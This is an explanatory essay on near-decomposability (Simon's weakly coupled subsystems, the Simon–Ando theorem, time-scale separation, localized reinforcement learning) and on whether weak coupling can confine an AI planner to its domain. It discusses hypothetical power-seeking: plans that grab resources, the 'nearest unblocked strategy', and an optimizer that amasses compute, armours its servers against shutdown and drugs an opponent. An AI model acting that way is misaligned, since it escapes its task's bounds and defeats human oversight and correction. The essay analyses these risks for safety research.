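# Near-decomposability and natural domain boundaries: can weak coupling confine an AI's planning?

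## What is a nearly decomposable system, and what has it to do with AI?

A nearly decomposable system has parts that fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) described such systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* and argued that they are common in nature. Many researchers expect highly capable AI systems to steer towards outcomes, which means choosing whatever actions bring a result about, anywhere in the world. Some people hope that this steering can be confined to one area, such as chemistry or software, but whether it can is an open question. Confinement requires boundaries between areas, and near-decomposability is one precise account of what those boundaries could be.

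### The hope of keeping a planner in one domain

Expecting AI to steer toward outcomes requires very few assumptions about machine psychology. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) introduction to AI as an extinction threat, argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. It defines a system's behaviour as goal-oriented if the system persistently changes the world to produce a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has desires or emotions. The chess program Stockfish already meets this definition, since it never goes easy on an opponent and switches to another line of play when the opponent spoils one. MIRI expects the same persistence from any system that can reliably finish long tasks in an unpredictable world.

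Another version of the argument is about plans rather than the AI that makes them. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, asks the reader to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. It argues that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to people, because human values are complicated and the ranking ignores them. The dialogue therefore attributes the danger to the difficulty of finding a plan that works, so even an AI that only printed plans would tend to print dangerous ones.

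A planner is any system that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes. The chess engine Stockfish is a harmless planner, and the hope for confinement starts from that observation. Stockfish plans only within chess, which is its domain. A domain is the part of the world, and the kinds of action in it, that people take a task to concern. Stockfish's domain is the 64 squares and the legal moves. The domain of an AI designing an enzyme is harder to delimit, since it would include something like protein chemistry, some laboratory equipment and perhaps a budget.

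At least one large developer has made a version of this hope a design goal. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the systems the company wants to build as "problem-oriented" and tending "towards the domain specific", and contrasts them with an unbounded entity that has a high degree of autonomy. Fortune (2025) read the slogan as a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta. A system might keep to its domain because developers trained it to, because they locked it in, or because little outside the domain makes any difference to its task. In the third case, the domain has a natural boundary, which exists because the causal links across it are weak and not because someone built a barrier there.

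Natural boundaries would be welcome because the alternatives have known gaps. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, argues that safe AI systems need not care about the same long-term outcomes as people do, and that they mainly need an aversion to rogue actions as such. He thinks developers have a fair chance of instilling this aversion. But he grants that it leaves an old worry, the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an AI with a long-term goal and an aversion to certain actions may settle on the closest plan that the aversion permits. An AI with nothing to gain outside its domain would have no reason to look for such a plan.

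One commenter on the Wentworth dialogue replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks: beat a grandmaster at chess, write a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solve the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), found a billion-dollar company, and so on up to taking over the galaxy. The argument about ranked plans has the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess, so something must separate the tasks where it works from those where it doesn't. Another commenter guessed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it, while a billion-dollar company is hard to build and entangled with everything. The guess is plausible, but it relies mostly on the word "isolated", and the commenter doesn't explain what isolation consists of or how much of the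 world has it.

### Simon's definition

Herbert Simon looked for properties that physical, biological and social systems share. He was wary of loose analogy, and the similarities he found go well beyond metaphor, according to the ecologist Simon Levin in *The Architect of Complexity*. Herbert Simon roughly defined a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that a person who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily infer how the whole behaves. Many such systems are hierarchies, a word he used without implying a chain of command. A hierarchy consists of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and so on down to whatever level the investigator treats as elementary. For example, organs consist of tissues, which consist of cells, and a book has chapters that have paragraphs.

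Subsystems are groups of parts that interact strongly with one another. A chart of who talks to whom in a society will show dense clusters, and those clusters are the subsystems, wherever their members live. In physics and biology, parts that interact strongly are usually close together, so the subsystems are visible in space. Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires are an exception because they carry strong and very specific interactions over great distances. In systems with such channels, closeness in space is a poorer guide to structure.

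He took the simplest case from gases. In a thin gas the molecules hardly affect one another, so for many purposes a physicist can treat each one as if the others were absent. Such a system is decomposable. As the gas gets denser, the forces between molecules are still weak but no longer negligible, and the system is then only nearly decomposable.

In this theory, the boundaries between subsystems always depend on a chosen threshold for how weak a link must be to count as a boundary. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, hydrogen bonds about 10, and van der Waals forces even less. If the threshold is just below the strength of a covalent bond, each molecule is a separate unit, but if it is just below the strength of a hydrogen bond, clusters of molecules count as single units.

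The example that made the idea famous comes from Simon's earlier work with the economist Albert Ando. In it, a building has outer walls that let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures differ widely between cubicles and between rooms. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

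The mathematics is the ordinary equation of heat flow. If all cubicles have the same heat capacity, and one chooses the units to suit, the temperature T_i of cubicle i changes at the rate

dT_i/dt = Σ_j r_ij (T_j − T_i)

where r_ij is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j for each degree of difference between them. For two cubicles with no common wall, r_ij is zero. It is large if they share a thin partition, and small but not zero if a room wall separates them. Now list the cubicles room by room and write all the coefficients in a square array. With three rooms the array has this form:

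| | Cubicles in room A | Cubicles in room B | Cubicles in room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cubicles in room A** | large where they adjoin | at most ε | at most ε |
| **Cubicles in room B** | at most ε | large where they adjoin | at most ε |
| **Cubicles in room C** | at most ε | at most ε | large where they adjoin |

In a nearly decomposable matrix, all the large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal. Every number outside the blocks is at most ε (epsilon), the coupling strength, which is small relative to the numbers inside the blocks.

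Simon stated two propositions about any system with such a matrix, and cited a proof. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way. In the building, each room first settles to its own average temperature almost as if the other rooms were not there. After that, room A responds only to the average temperature of room B, regardless of which cubicle in room B was the hot one. Simon's diagram has eight cubicles in three rooms, so after the first few hours three thermometers, one in each room, describe the building as well as eight.

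Under the second proposition, the rooms still affect one another in the long run. They all end at the same temperature, so each room's long-run temperature depends on every other room. Weak coupling delays the influence between rooms and removes its detail, but does not prevent it. A planner's horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts the effects of its actions, is therefore important.

### Why Simon expected such systems

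Simon illustrates his best-known reason with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts and has to put his work down whenever a customer telephones. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. Hora makes stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the small piece he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

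Simon estimated how much longer Tempus takes than Hora to make a watch. Suppose the chance of an interruption while either man adds a part is p = 0.01. Tempus then completes a watch with probability 0.99 to the power 1,000, by Simon's figure 44 times in a million attempts. Hora completes a subassembly with probability 0.99 to the power 10, about nine times in ten. Tempus therefore needs some 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. He also loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption, 100 parts against five. But Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself). The ratio is therefore 20,000 × 20 / 111, or roughly 3,600, which Simon gave as about 4,000. A full count of the expected steps gives a ratio closer to 2,000, because most of Hora's time goes into assemblies that succeed, and those take ten steps, not five.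 Simon said that nobody should take the number seriously, and he thought his assumptions probably understated the advantage of hierarchy by a large factor.

He concluded that complex forms evolve from simple ones much faster if there are stable intermediate forms on the way. Most of the complex things we see around us will therefore be hierarchies, because those have had time to evolve. No designer has to intervene, since the pieces that happen to be stable are the ones that last.

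This is a good argument for stable parts, but it gives less reason to expect weak links between the parts once the system is complete. A finished watch is a poor example of a nearly decomposable system, since a fault in one subassembly can stop all the rest. Simon gave another reason to expect weak links, which is that the capacity for strong bonds is limited. An atom can form only so many covalent bonds, and once atoms have combined and exhausted that capacity, the resulting molecules interact only through weaker forces. He saw something similar in society. A person can carry on only one conversation at a time and cannot be a friend to large numbers of people, so most social ties are weak. But that limit comes from human attention, and it may not apply to software that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

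Separable structure also makes problems far easier to solve. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, he can work on the dials one at a time and needs about 500. Any problem-solver with limited capacity gains by working on one piece at a time where the problem allows it. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies this idea to teams of language-model agents, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and treats dividing the work among them as the way to get reliable results. The computation saved gives even a planner that is indifferent to domain boundaries some reason to stay within its domain, though that reason gets weaker as computing power gets cheaper.

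Simon generalized this into what he called the "empty world hypothesis", that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things". He argued that a passable picture of the world needs to include only a very small share of the possible interactions. If he was right, there is good reason to hope that an AI's planning can be confined, since most of what a planner could affect would be nearly irrelevant to its goal.

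He acknowledged that, among all the systems one can think of, those with a nearly decomposable matrix are "vanishingly few", and that there are even fewer if ε must be smaller. But in nature, he said, the rare systems are those in which everything affects everything else about equally. He supported this with examples rather than a count, and he had to modify the idea to fit one of them. The flows of goods between industries show blocks of strong links, but household consumption is strongly linked to most of the other blocks. He also wondered whether the hierarchy lies in the world or in what observers are able to understand.

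### Two claims behind confinement

The case for natural confinement combines two claims. The first is that weak coupling creates real boundaries between parts of the world. The second is that these boundaries hold under strong optimization, meaning search over so many options, or with so many resources, that it reaches options ordinary search would not. People can easily accept the first claim and then assume the second, but in his paper Simon argues only for the first.

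The coefficients r_ij describe the building's walls as they stand, and both propositions assume that the coefficients stay fixed. Suppose somebody in room A badly wants room C to be warm. If all she can do is turn up a heater in her own room, room C will take a long time to warm up. But she might open a door, drill a hole, or carry the heater down the corridor, and any of these replaces a coefficient of size ε with a large one. The propositions are correct for a building with fixed coefficients, but they don't account for an occupant who can change them.

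*Rich domain*, a short entry in a reference work on AI alignment, puts the same concern in terms of search. It calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and its known mechanics give them no easy way to rule out an outcome. The entry ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than the game of go considered as pure logic, because even a trivial game, when played in the real world, involves an opponent with a nervous system and a board that somebody can tamper with. It advises flagging any belief that a domain is narrow as an assumption, because a more intelligent system could find and exploit even a tiny loophole in the reasoning behind that belief.

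Commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* raised the same objection more bluntly. One wrote that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer is not safe even at chess, because it might amass computing power to make sure of its moves, armour its servers so that nobody could switch it off, and drug the grandmaster. Another pointed out that existing chess programs only play chess because programmers could describe the whole space of moves and gave the programs no means of acting outside it. If so, Stockfish is confined by a barrier that people built, and is little evidence about natural boundaries.

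The commenter who had drawn up the list of tasks did not dispute what an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would do, but he asked whether the first AI able to do a given useful task would have to be that powerful. That AI might be much better at science than at taking over the world, just as people are better at building civilizations than at mathematics. I think this is the right way to put the second claim, because it becomes a question of degree. We can then ask how weak the coupling must be, and how limited the search, for the planner's best plan to stay within the domain.

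## What does the Simon–Ando theorem prove about time scales?

Simon's two propositions about the building rest on a theorem that Simon and Ando had proved a year earlier in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). The theorem says that a nearly decomposable system behaves approximately like two simpler systems added together. One consists of the subsystems with every link between them removed, and it accounts for the short run. The other is an aggregate system with a single variable for each subsystem, such as a room's average temperature, and it accounts for the long run. Economists could use the result to justify ignoring weak links when they studied one market at a time. It is useful for the question of confinement because it shows how long anyone can treat a subsystem as if it were alone.

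### The theorem and its phases

The theorem is easiest to state for a system that moves at random among a finite number of states. A stochastic matrix lists the probabilities of the moves. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that a system now in state i will be in state j one step later, so each row adds up to 1. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, divides the states into two blocks, which gives a matrix A of this form:

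| | To block 1 | To block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **From block 1** | A₁ | E₁ |
| **From block 2** | E₂ | A₂ |

The entries of A₁ and A₂ are all larger than those of E₁ and E₂, so most of the system's moves stay within a block. The matrix Aᵏ, the kth power of A, holds the probabilities of getting from one state to another in k steps. The theorem describes how Aᵏ changes as k grows.

During a rather short initial run of steps, the two diagonal blocks of Aᵏ approach matrices F₁ and F₂, each of which has identical rows. Identical rows mean that if the system began in block 1 and is still there, its chance of being in any particular state of that block does not depend on where in the block it began.

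As k grows further, both rows of blocks approach (αF₁, βF₂), where α and β are fixed numbers. In the limit, even the block the system started in makes no difference. The proportions inside the settled blocks F₁ and F₂ are still those reached early on, while the shares α and β settle only in the long run.

Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, describe the same phases by following one list of probabilities, x, through time. The first changes come from the large entries inside the blocks. When these have run their course, the system enters a period of short-term stabilization, in which

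x ≈ (α₁c₁, α₂c₂, …, αₖcₖ)

Here cᵢ is the list of proportions inside block i, and αᵢ is the total probability in that block, which depends on where the system started. Then comes what they call middle-run evolution, when the small entries outside the blocks begin to tell:

x ≈ (β₁c₁, β₂c₂, …, βₖcₖ)

The proportions cᵢ within each block are the same as before. Only the block totals βᵢ change with time, and they change together in a predictable way until the whole system reaches equilibrium. Ando and Simon valued this because it let them work out an economy's distant equilibrium from early observations. The proportions within blocks are visible early and hardly change afterwards, so the remaining calculation needs only one number per block.

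The proportions cᵢ differ slightly from those of an isolated block. Meyer and Wessell obtain them from the block's stochastic complement, a matrix with two terms. The first term covers ordinary steps inside the block. The second covers excursions, in which the system leaves the block, spends any number of steps outside and returns, and it counts each excursion as a single step. Even the short-run description of a block therefore includes a correction for the rest of the system, but the correction is small because excursions are rare.

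Meyer and Wessell also use the theorem in reverse, to find unknown groups in data. They build a matrix from how often different clustering methods put each pair of items together, then repeatedly apply it to a starting list of numbers. Items whose numbers soon become nearly equal form a group. An observer could look for a system's boundaries in the same way, by watching which parts settle together, but would still not know how weak the links between them must be. Meyer and Wessell measure coupling by the share of the matrix's total that lies outside the diagonal blocks, and they note that no particular value of this share makes a matrix nearly uncoupled, so it is useful only for comparisons.

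### Why the time scales separate

The separation comes from the matrix's eigenvalues. A linear system has certain patterns, its eigenvectors, that keep their shape and only shrink or grow. Each pattern's eigenvalue gives the rate at which it does so, and any starting state is a sum of these patterns. In the heat-flow building, each pattern fades in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is its rate and t is time.

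If no heat crosses between the rooms, each room keeps its total heat forever, so there is one pattern per room with a rate of exactly zero. All other patterns are temperature differences inside a room, and they fade fast. When a little heat leaks through the walls between rooms, the building's total heat is still constant, which keeps one rate at zero, but the other zeros become small positive numbers of order ε. The fast rates hardly change. The rates therefore fall into a slow group, with one rate per room, and a fast group with all the rest. The gap between these groups is the time-scale separation.

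Dayar and Stewart's *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* illustrates this with a matrix from Pierre-Jacques Courtois, a computer scientist who developed the theory in the 1970s for computer systems and queues. The matrix has eight states in blocks of three, two and three, and the chance of leaving a block in one step is at most 0.001. Each pattern shrinks by a factor of its eigenvalue λ at every step, so the slow patterns are those with λ close to 1. A direct calculation gives 1, 0.9998 and 0.9985 for the three largest eigenvalues, and 0.75 for the next. Differences inside a block therefore fade within a few steps. The first two blocks come into balance with each other over roughly 700 steps. The third takes about 5,000 steps to come into balance with them, because the system leaves it only about once in 10,000 steps. Some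 boundaries in a system can therefore last much longer than others.

These figures describe averages over many runs. In a single run, the system stays in one block for a long time and then jumps to another. If the chance of leaving is 0.001 per step, somebody who watches for 500 steps has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no crossing, and might conclude that crossing is impossible.

### Two rooms with two cubicles each

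A small version of Simon's building makes the timing concrete. Room A has cubicles A1 and A2, and room B has cubicles B1 and B2. The coefficient for heat flow between the two cubicles of a room is 1 per hour. A1 faces B1 through the wall between the rooms, A2 faces B2, and the coefficient for each of these pairs is ε = 0.01 per hour. The temperature of A1 then changes at the rate

dA1/dt = (A2 − A1) + 0.01 (B1 − A1)

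and the other three equations have the same form. The system has four patterns:

| Pattern | Rate per hour | Time to fade to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| All four cubicles equally warm | 0 | never fades |
| Room A warmer than room B | 0.02 | 50 hours |
| A1 and B1 warmer than A2 and B2 | 2 | half an hour |
| A1 and B2 warmer than A2 and B1 | 2.02 | just under half an hour |

Suppose the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 18 and 12 degrees. Room A then has a mean of 25 degrees and room B a mean of 15, a gap of 10 degrees. Someone who ignores room B will predict that room A's mean stays at 25. The last column below gives that prediction's error as a share of the original gap.

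| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Error in A's mean from ignoring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 0% |
| 1 hour | 25.6 | 24.2 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 1% |
| 5 hours | 24.5 | 24.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 5% |
| 50 hours | 21.8 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 32% |
| 200 hours | 20.1 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 49% |

After five hours the cubicles in each room are within a thousandth of a degree of each other, while the rooms are still nine degrees apart. The error is exactly (1 − e^(−2εt))/2 of the initial gap between the rooms. This is close to εt at first, so the error initially grows by about 1 per cent of that gap per hour. It levels off at half the gap, when the whole building is at 20 degrees.

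### An approximation with an expiry date

Treating a subsystem as if it were alone is thus an approximation that holds only for a time of order 1/ε. A planner that can tolerate an error of 5 per cent may ignore the other room for about five hours. If the wall insulated ten times better, the planner could do so for about 50 hours.

Once the approximation is no longer accurate, Simon's second proposition applies, and the planner needs only room B's mean. In the example, room A's mean changes at a rate of exactly 0.01 times the difference between the two means. This aggregate description remains accurate all the way to equilibrium.

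It is exact here because both cubicles of a room have the same total link to the other room. Dayar and Stewart call such a system lumpable. They expect few of the Markov chains (systems that move at random according to a stochastic matrix) in real applications to be lumpable, but they show that every nearly decomposable chain is approximately lumpable. If only A1 and B1 shared a wall, room A's temperature would depend on which cubicle of room B was the warm one, but only briefly and slightly. If B1 and B2 swapped their starting temperatures, room A's mean would afterwards differ by about 0.015 degrees.

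A planner's horizon thus determines how much of the world it has reason to consider, and in how much detail. A planner in A1 needs the temperature of A2 if it plans minutes ahead, only its own room's mean if it plans a few hours ahead, and the means of both rooms if it plans a week ahead. Simon noted a similar pattern in firms, where people generally believe that executives plan further ahead the higher they are in the hierarchy. The result is mixed for confinement, because a planner with a long horizon has reason to look past the boundary, and the theorem shows only that a summary of what is there will be enough.

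### How large the error can be

In Simon's definition, ε limits each link between subsystems separately, but many weak links can add up. If the building had 101 rooms instead of two, and pipes connected every cubicle to its counterpart in every other room with the same weak coefficient of 0.01, differences between rooms would fade at a rate of 1.01 per hour instead of 0.02. They would last about an hour, compared with half an hour for differences inside a room, so the separation of time scales would almost disappear even though no single link is stronger. For this reason, Dayar and Stewart measure the degree of coupling by the largest total probability of leaving a block from any state in it. Showing that each of a domain's links is weak is therefore not enough to show that the domain is isolated.

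Courtois worked out how accurate the aggregation is. His method solves each block separately, then solves a small matrix for the movement between blocks, and combines the results. The error is of order ε, the maximum coupling between blocks (Truffet, 2016, *Near Complete Decomposability*). Later methods achieve errors that shrink with higher powers of ε. Courtois and Louchard (1976) did a similar analysis for approximating the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the whole matrix from those of the separate blocks.

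"Of order ε" means that halving the coupling roughly halves the error, but the size of the error also depends on how quickly the blocks settle. Suppose somebody insulates the partition inside each room until its coefficient is 0.02 instead of 1. Differences inside a room then take 25 hours to fade, while differences between the rooms still take 50. Heat now arrives from room B while room A is still far from settled, so one thermometer per room is no longer enough. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, which extends Courtois's procedure beyond stochastic matrices, requires each subsystem to have just one significant root (eigenvalue), meaning one slow pattern. A domain whose two parts are coupled as weakly to each other as to the outside does not qualify, and an analyst would have to treat it as two domains.

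The long-run balance between blocks is a separate difficulty, because it depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities. Suppose we estimate that a system with two blocks leaves either one with probability 0.001 per step, so that in the long run it spends half its time in each. If the true probability of leaving the first block is 0.002, the system will spend only a third of its time there. An error of 0.001 in the matrix has moved the long-run answer by 17 percentage points. *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains* finds that such systems are quite sensitive to small errors in their probabilities. Dayar and Stewart ran into a related problem when they calculated upper and lower limits for the long-run probability of each block and found that the limits were generally not tight.

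Barlow, in *Perturbation results for nearly uncoupled Markov chains with applications to iterative methods*, finds, however, that when the errors have a suitable structure the problem is usually well conditioned, meaning that small errors have small effects. In the example above, for instance, if an analyst knows each probability of leaving to within 1 per cent of its own size, the long-run shares are off by at most half a percentage point. The weak links therefore have to be measured with about the same relative accuracy as the strong ones, and an analyst who has ignored them because they are weak is unlikely to have done that.

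For a planner with a limited horizon, the approximation error along the way may matter more than the long-run equilibrium. *Markov Chain Aggregation with Error Bounds on Transient Distributions* bounds how much this error can grow at each step. By adding up these bounds, an analyst can calculate how long the error is guaranteed to stay within what the task allows.

### Systems that are not linear

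The classical theorem covers only linear systems, which have no thresholds or tipping points and in which, for example, doubling a temperature difference doubles the flow of heat. Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, extend the result to nonlinear systems, provided that the subsystems and the aggregate system are all contracting. A system is contracting if two copies of it that start in different states and receive the same outside influences approach each other exponentially fast. A contracting subsystem's starting state therefore soon stops mattering, much as the starting point inside a block does in the linear theorem.

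Under these conditions there is a critical coupling strength, ε_c, which marks how far apart the time scales have to be. If ε is below it, then after a time of about

(1/β_f + 1/(εβ_g)) · log(1/ε)

the whole system stays within a distance of order ε from what the aggregate model predicts. Here β_f is the rate at which the subsystems converge, and εβ_g is the much slower rate at which the aggregate system does.

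Bousquet and Slotine illustrate this with a building of two floors, each with two rooms. An air conditioner is meant to even out the temperatures of one room upstairs and one downstairs, but its thermostats are swapped, so it warms the warmer room and cools the cooler one. For their chosen law of heat flow, the critical coupling strength ε_c is about 0.2. They simulated the building from random starting temperatures at different coupling strengths. At half the critical strength, it behaved as the approximation predicts. At 2.5 times the critical strength, it had several possible resting states, which the approximation does not predict, and at five times it was often unstable.

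The critical value is a safe limit, and the approximation may well hold somewhat above it. Engineers can calculate it from the properties of the parts, which gives them a numerical threshold for "weak" coupling. The requirement gets stricter when subsystems contain smaller subsystems, since Bousquet and Slotine expect the critical values at successive levels to multiply. If ε_c were 0.2 at each of three levels, the smallest parts would have to settle about 125 times as fast as the whole.

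They also qualify Simon's statement that subsystems affect one another only "in an aggregate way". Fast fluctuations inside a subsystem average out over time, and its neighbours then respond to its settled state. A room settles to a single temperature, but other subsystems may settle to states with many components, each of which can have a separate effect outside. For neighbours to respond only to an average across the subsystem, the links must be few in kind as well as weak (the coupling must have low rank). This weakens the assurance from the linear example, because a long-range planner could need a long summary of a subsystem.

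The contraction condition also excludes many real systems. A computer's memory, a genome and a signed contract are useful because their earlier states continue to affect later ones. If a faint signal from outside changes one bit in a memory, the change stays, and no process inside the subsystem averages it away. Bousquet and Slotine's theorem gives no guarantee for such subsystems, which are common in the domains where people would most like an AI's effects to stay local, such as software and law.

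### What counts as outside depends on the time scale

A variable is exogenous if nothing else in the model affects it. Naftali Weinberger's *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* argues that which variables are exogenous can change with the time scale. It builds on Simon's later work with Yumi Iwasaki, which analysed a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. In the short run, depth affects outflow: pouring in a bucket of water raises the depth and the pressure at the drain, so more water flows out. Eventually the tub settles at the depth where outflow equals inflow, and over that longer time only the tap determines the outflow. Widening the drain lowers the settled depth but doesn't change the settled outflow. A causal diagram that is correct for the first minute is therefore wrong for the settled state.

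Iwasaki and Simon defined two operations for moving between such diagrams. Equilibration zooms out to a time scale so long that a variable seems to reach its resting value at once. Exogenization zooms in to a time scale so short that the modeller can drop very weak influences and treat very slow variables as constants. Weinberger applies exogenization to an example in which a field's wheat output depends on rainfall and the acres planted. Over several years, rainfall is clearly exogenous, since crops do not affect it. Over a century, agriculture influences the climate, so rainfall is part of the system.

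Weinberger concedes that exogenization is an idealization, because the variable was never truly independent. But he thinks even a better model would need such idealizations. Causal models consist of assumptions about what is independent of what, and in these systems independence depends on the time scale.

A planner's domain depends on its time horizon in the same way. If the task is to raise next year's harvest, the planner can take the weather as given, and the climate is outside its domain. If the task is to grow as much wheat as possible over the next hundred years, the planner has to consider its effect on rainfall. The links and barriers between the farm and the climate are the same in both cases. Whoever sets a planner's horizon therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, which boundaries it will have reason to cross.

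All of these results describe a system that runs by itself. Ando and Simon's theorem takes a fixed matrix and a starting state, with no later intervention. Bousquet and Slotine do allow an outside input, but it must be bounded, change only on the slow time scale, and follow a schedule instead of responding to what the system does. An occupant who watches the thermometers and adjusts a heater from minute to minute does not meet those conditions. In the two-room building, ignoring the other room leads, after an hour, to an error of 1 per cent of the temperature gap between the rooms. An agent with a strong enough heater can choose that gap, and so change the size of the error.

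## When can a planner safely ignore the rest of the world?

A planner acts on the system it belongs to, which nothing in the Simon–Ando theorem does, so we need to know how much of the world can affect its choice of action.

### Two halves that never interact

The alignment researcher Alex Turner describes this case in *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. A person lives in the left half of a universe and an AI in the right half, and nothing in one half can affect the other. The person supplies the AI's utility function, which gives each possible history of the universe a number, and after that no information passes between the halves until the end of time. The utility is a sum over the halves:

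u(history) = u_left(left half) + u_right(right half)

When the AI compares two actions, neither changes the left half, so the left-hand term has the same expected value for both and drops out of the comparison. The AI therefore has no reason to kill the person or seek power over them, however capable it is and however badly the person chose its goal. Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends partly on the structure of the agent's environment.

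Without causal links between the halves, the AI cannot affect the left half. Because its objective is a sum of separate terms for the two halves, it has no reason to learn about the left half either. If it instead wanted the two halves to match, it still could not affect the left half, but its best action would depend on what was there, so it would have a reason to model the people in it.

Turner limits the argument to an AI that uses something like causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. Under other theories, he notes, the AI might commit to minimizing human utility unless the left half served its goal. One commenter added that an AI with no people around it may still try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Isolation protects the people in the left half, but Turner expects most badly specified goals to leave the AI's own half worthless.

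Complete isolation also makes an AI hard to correct and of little use. Another commenter pointed out that it prevents people from giving the AI feedback on its behaviour, which many promising approaches to alignment depend on. An AI that designs enzymes has to affect at least the people who will make them. Any useful planner will therefore have some links to the rest of the world. The practical question is how much it can ignore when those links are weak or the rest of the world is far away.

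### Influence that travels one link at a time

The strongest positive results come from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study a network with an agent at each node. Each agent has a state, such as the queue of cars on a stretch of road, and takes actions, such as switching a traffic light. Its next state depends only on its action, its current state and its neighbours' current states. Its reward at each step depends on its own state and action, and lies between 0 and r.

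A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Every policy here is localized, meaning each agent looks only at its own state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the planning horizon by weighting a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of its immediate value. If an agent can earn at most r per step, its total discounted reward is at most r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

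The Q-function Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward that agent i can expect if the whole network starts in state s, the agents first take the actions a, and all of them then follow their policies. Stored as a table, it needs one row for each combination of the agents' states and actions. If each agent has two states and two actions, a network of 20 agents needs about a trillion rows.

Most of that detail hardly matters to agent i. Divide the network into the nodes at most κ links away from agent i ("near") and all the others ("far"). The exponential decay property holds if there are constants c and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that for every agent, every κ and every set of localized policies

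|Q_i(near, far) − Q_i(near, far′)| ≤ c ρ^(κ+1)

Here far and far′ are any two settings of the states and actions outside the neighbourhood, so changing everything more than κ links away changes the agent's value by at most cρ^(κ+1).

Qu and colleagues prove that the property always holds in this model with ρ = γ and c = r/(1 − γ). Influence travels one link per step, because a state depends only on neighbouring states one step earlier and no agent reacts to anything beyond its own state. A change more than κ links away therefore cannot reach agent i before step κ + 1, and until then the agent's expected rewards are the same whatever is out there. From that step on, they can differ by at most r per step. The discounted total of these differences is at most

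rγ^(κ+1) + rγ^(κ+2) + … = rγ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ)

The agent can then use a truncated Q-function, which covers only nearby nodes and substitutes arbitrary values for the rest. For agents on a line with κ = 2, the table shrinks to 1,024 rows, however long the line is.

Qu and colleagues tested the method on 36 simulated wireless users in a grid, where neighbours could block each other's transmissions. With γ = 0.7, agents that learned from neighbours one link away did better than agents that learned only from themselves, and including neighbours two links away added little. They also beat a standard protocol that had been given each access point's success rate, which the agents lacked.

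### The horizon sets the size of the domain

For r = 1, the largest possible value is 10 with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99. The table gives the bound as a share of that maximum. The last two columns show how far the neighbourhood must reach to bring the bound below 1 per cent, and how many agents it then contains on a square grid where each agent has four neighbours.

| γ | Rough horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Bound at κ = 5 | Bound at κ = 50 | κ needed for 1% | Agents within that distance |
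|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 53% | 0.5% | 43 | 3,785 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 94% | 60% | 458 | about 420,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99% | 95% | 4,602 | about 42 million |

A planner with a short horizon therefore has a small domain, but one with a long horizon may not. The column for κ = 5 also matters because hardly anything is 50 links away in a network where short chains connect everybody.

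A bound of 60 per cent means that distant events matter at most that much, and they may matter less. In the wireless simulation, the bound at one link was 49 per cent, yet looking further helped little. But some systems reach the bound. Suppose each agent on a long line copies its left-hand neighbour's state at every step, and earns 1 whenever its own state is "on". If everything more than κ links to the left of agent i is on instead of off, agent i earns 1 instead of 0 at every step from κ + 1 onwards, and the difference in value is exactly γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ). Digital communication lines work much like this, because engineers build them to pass signals on without loss.

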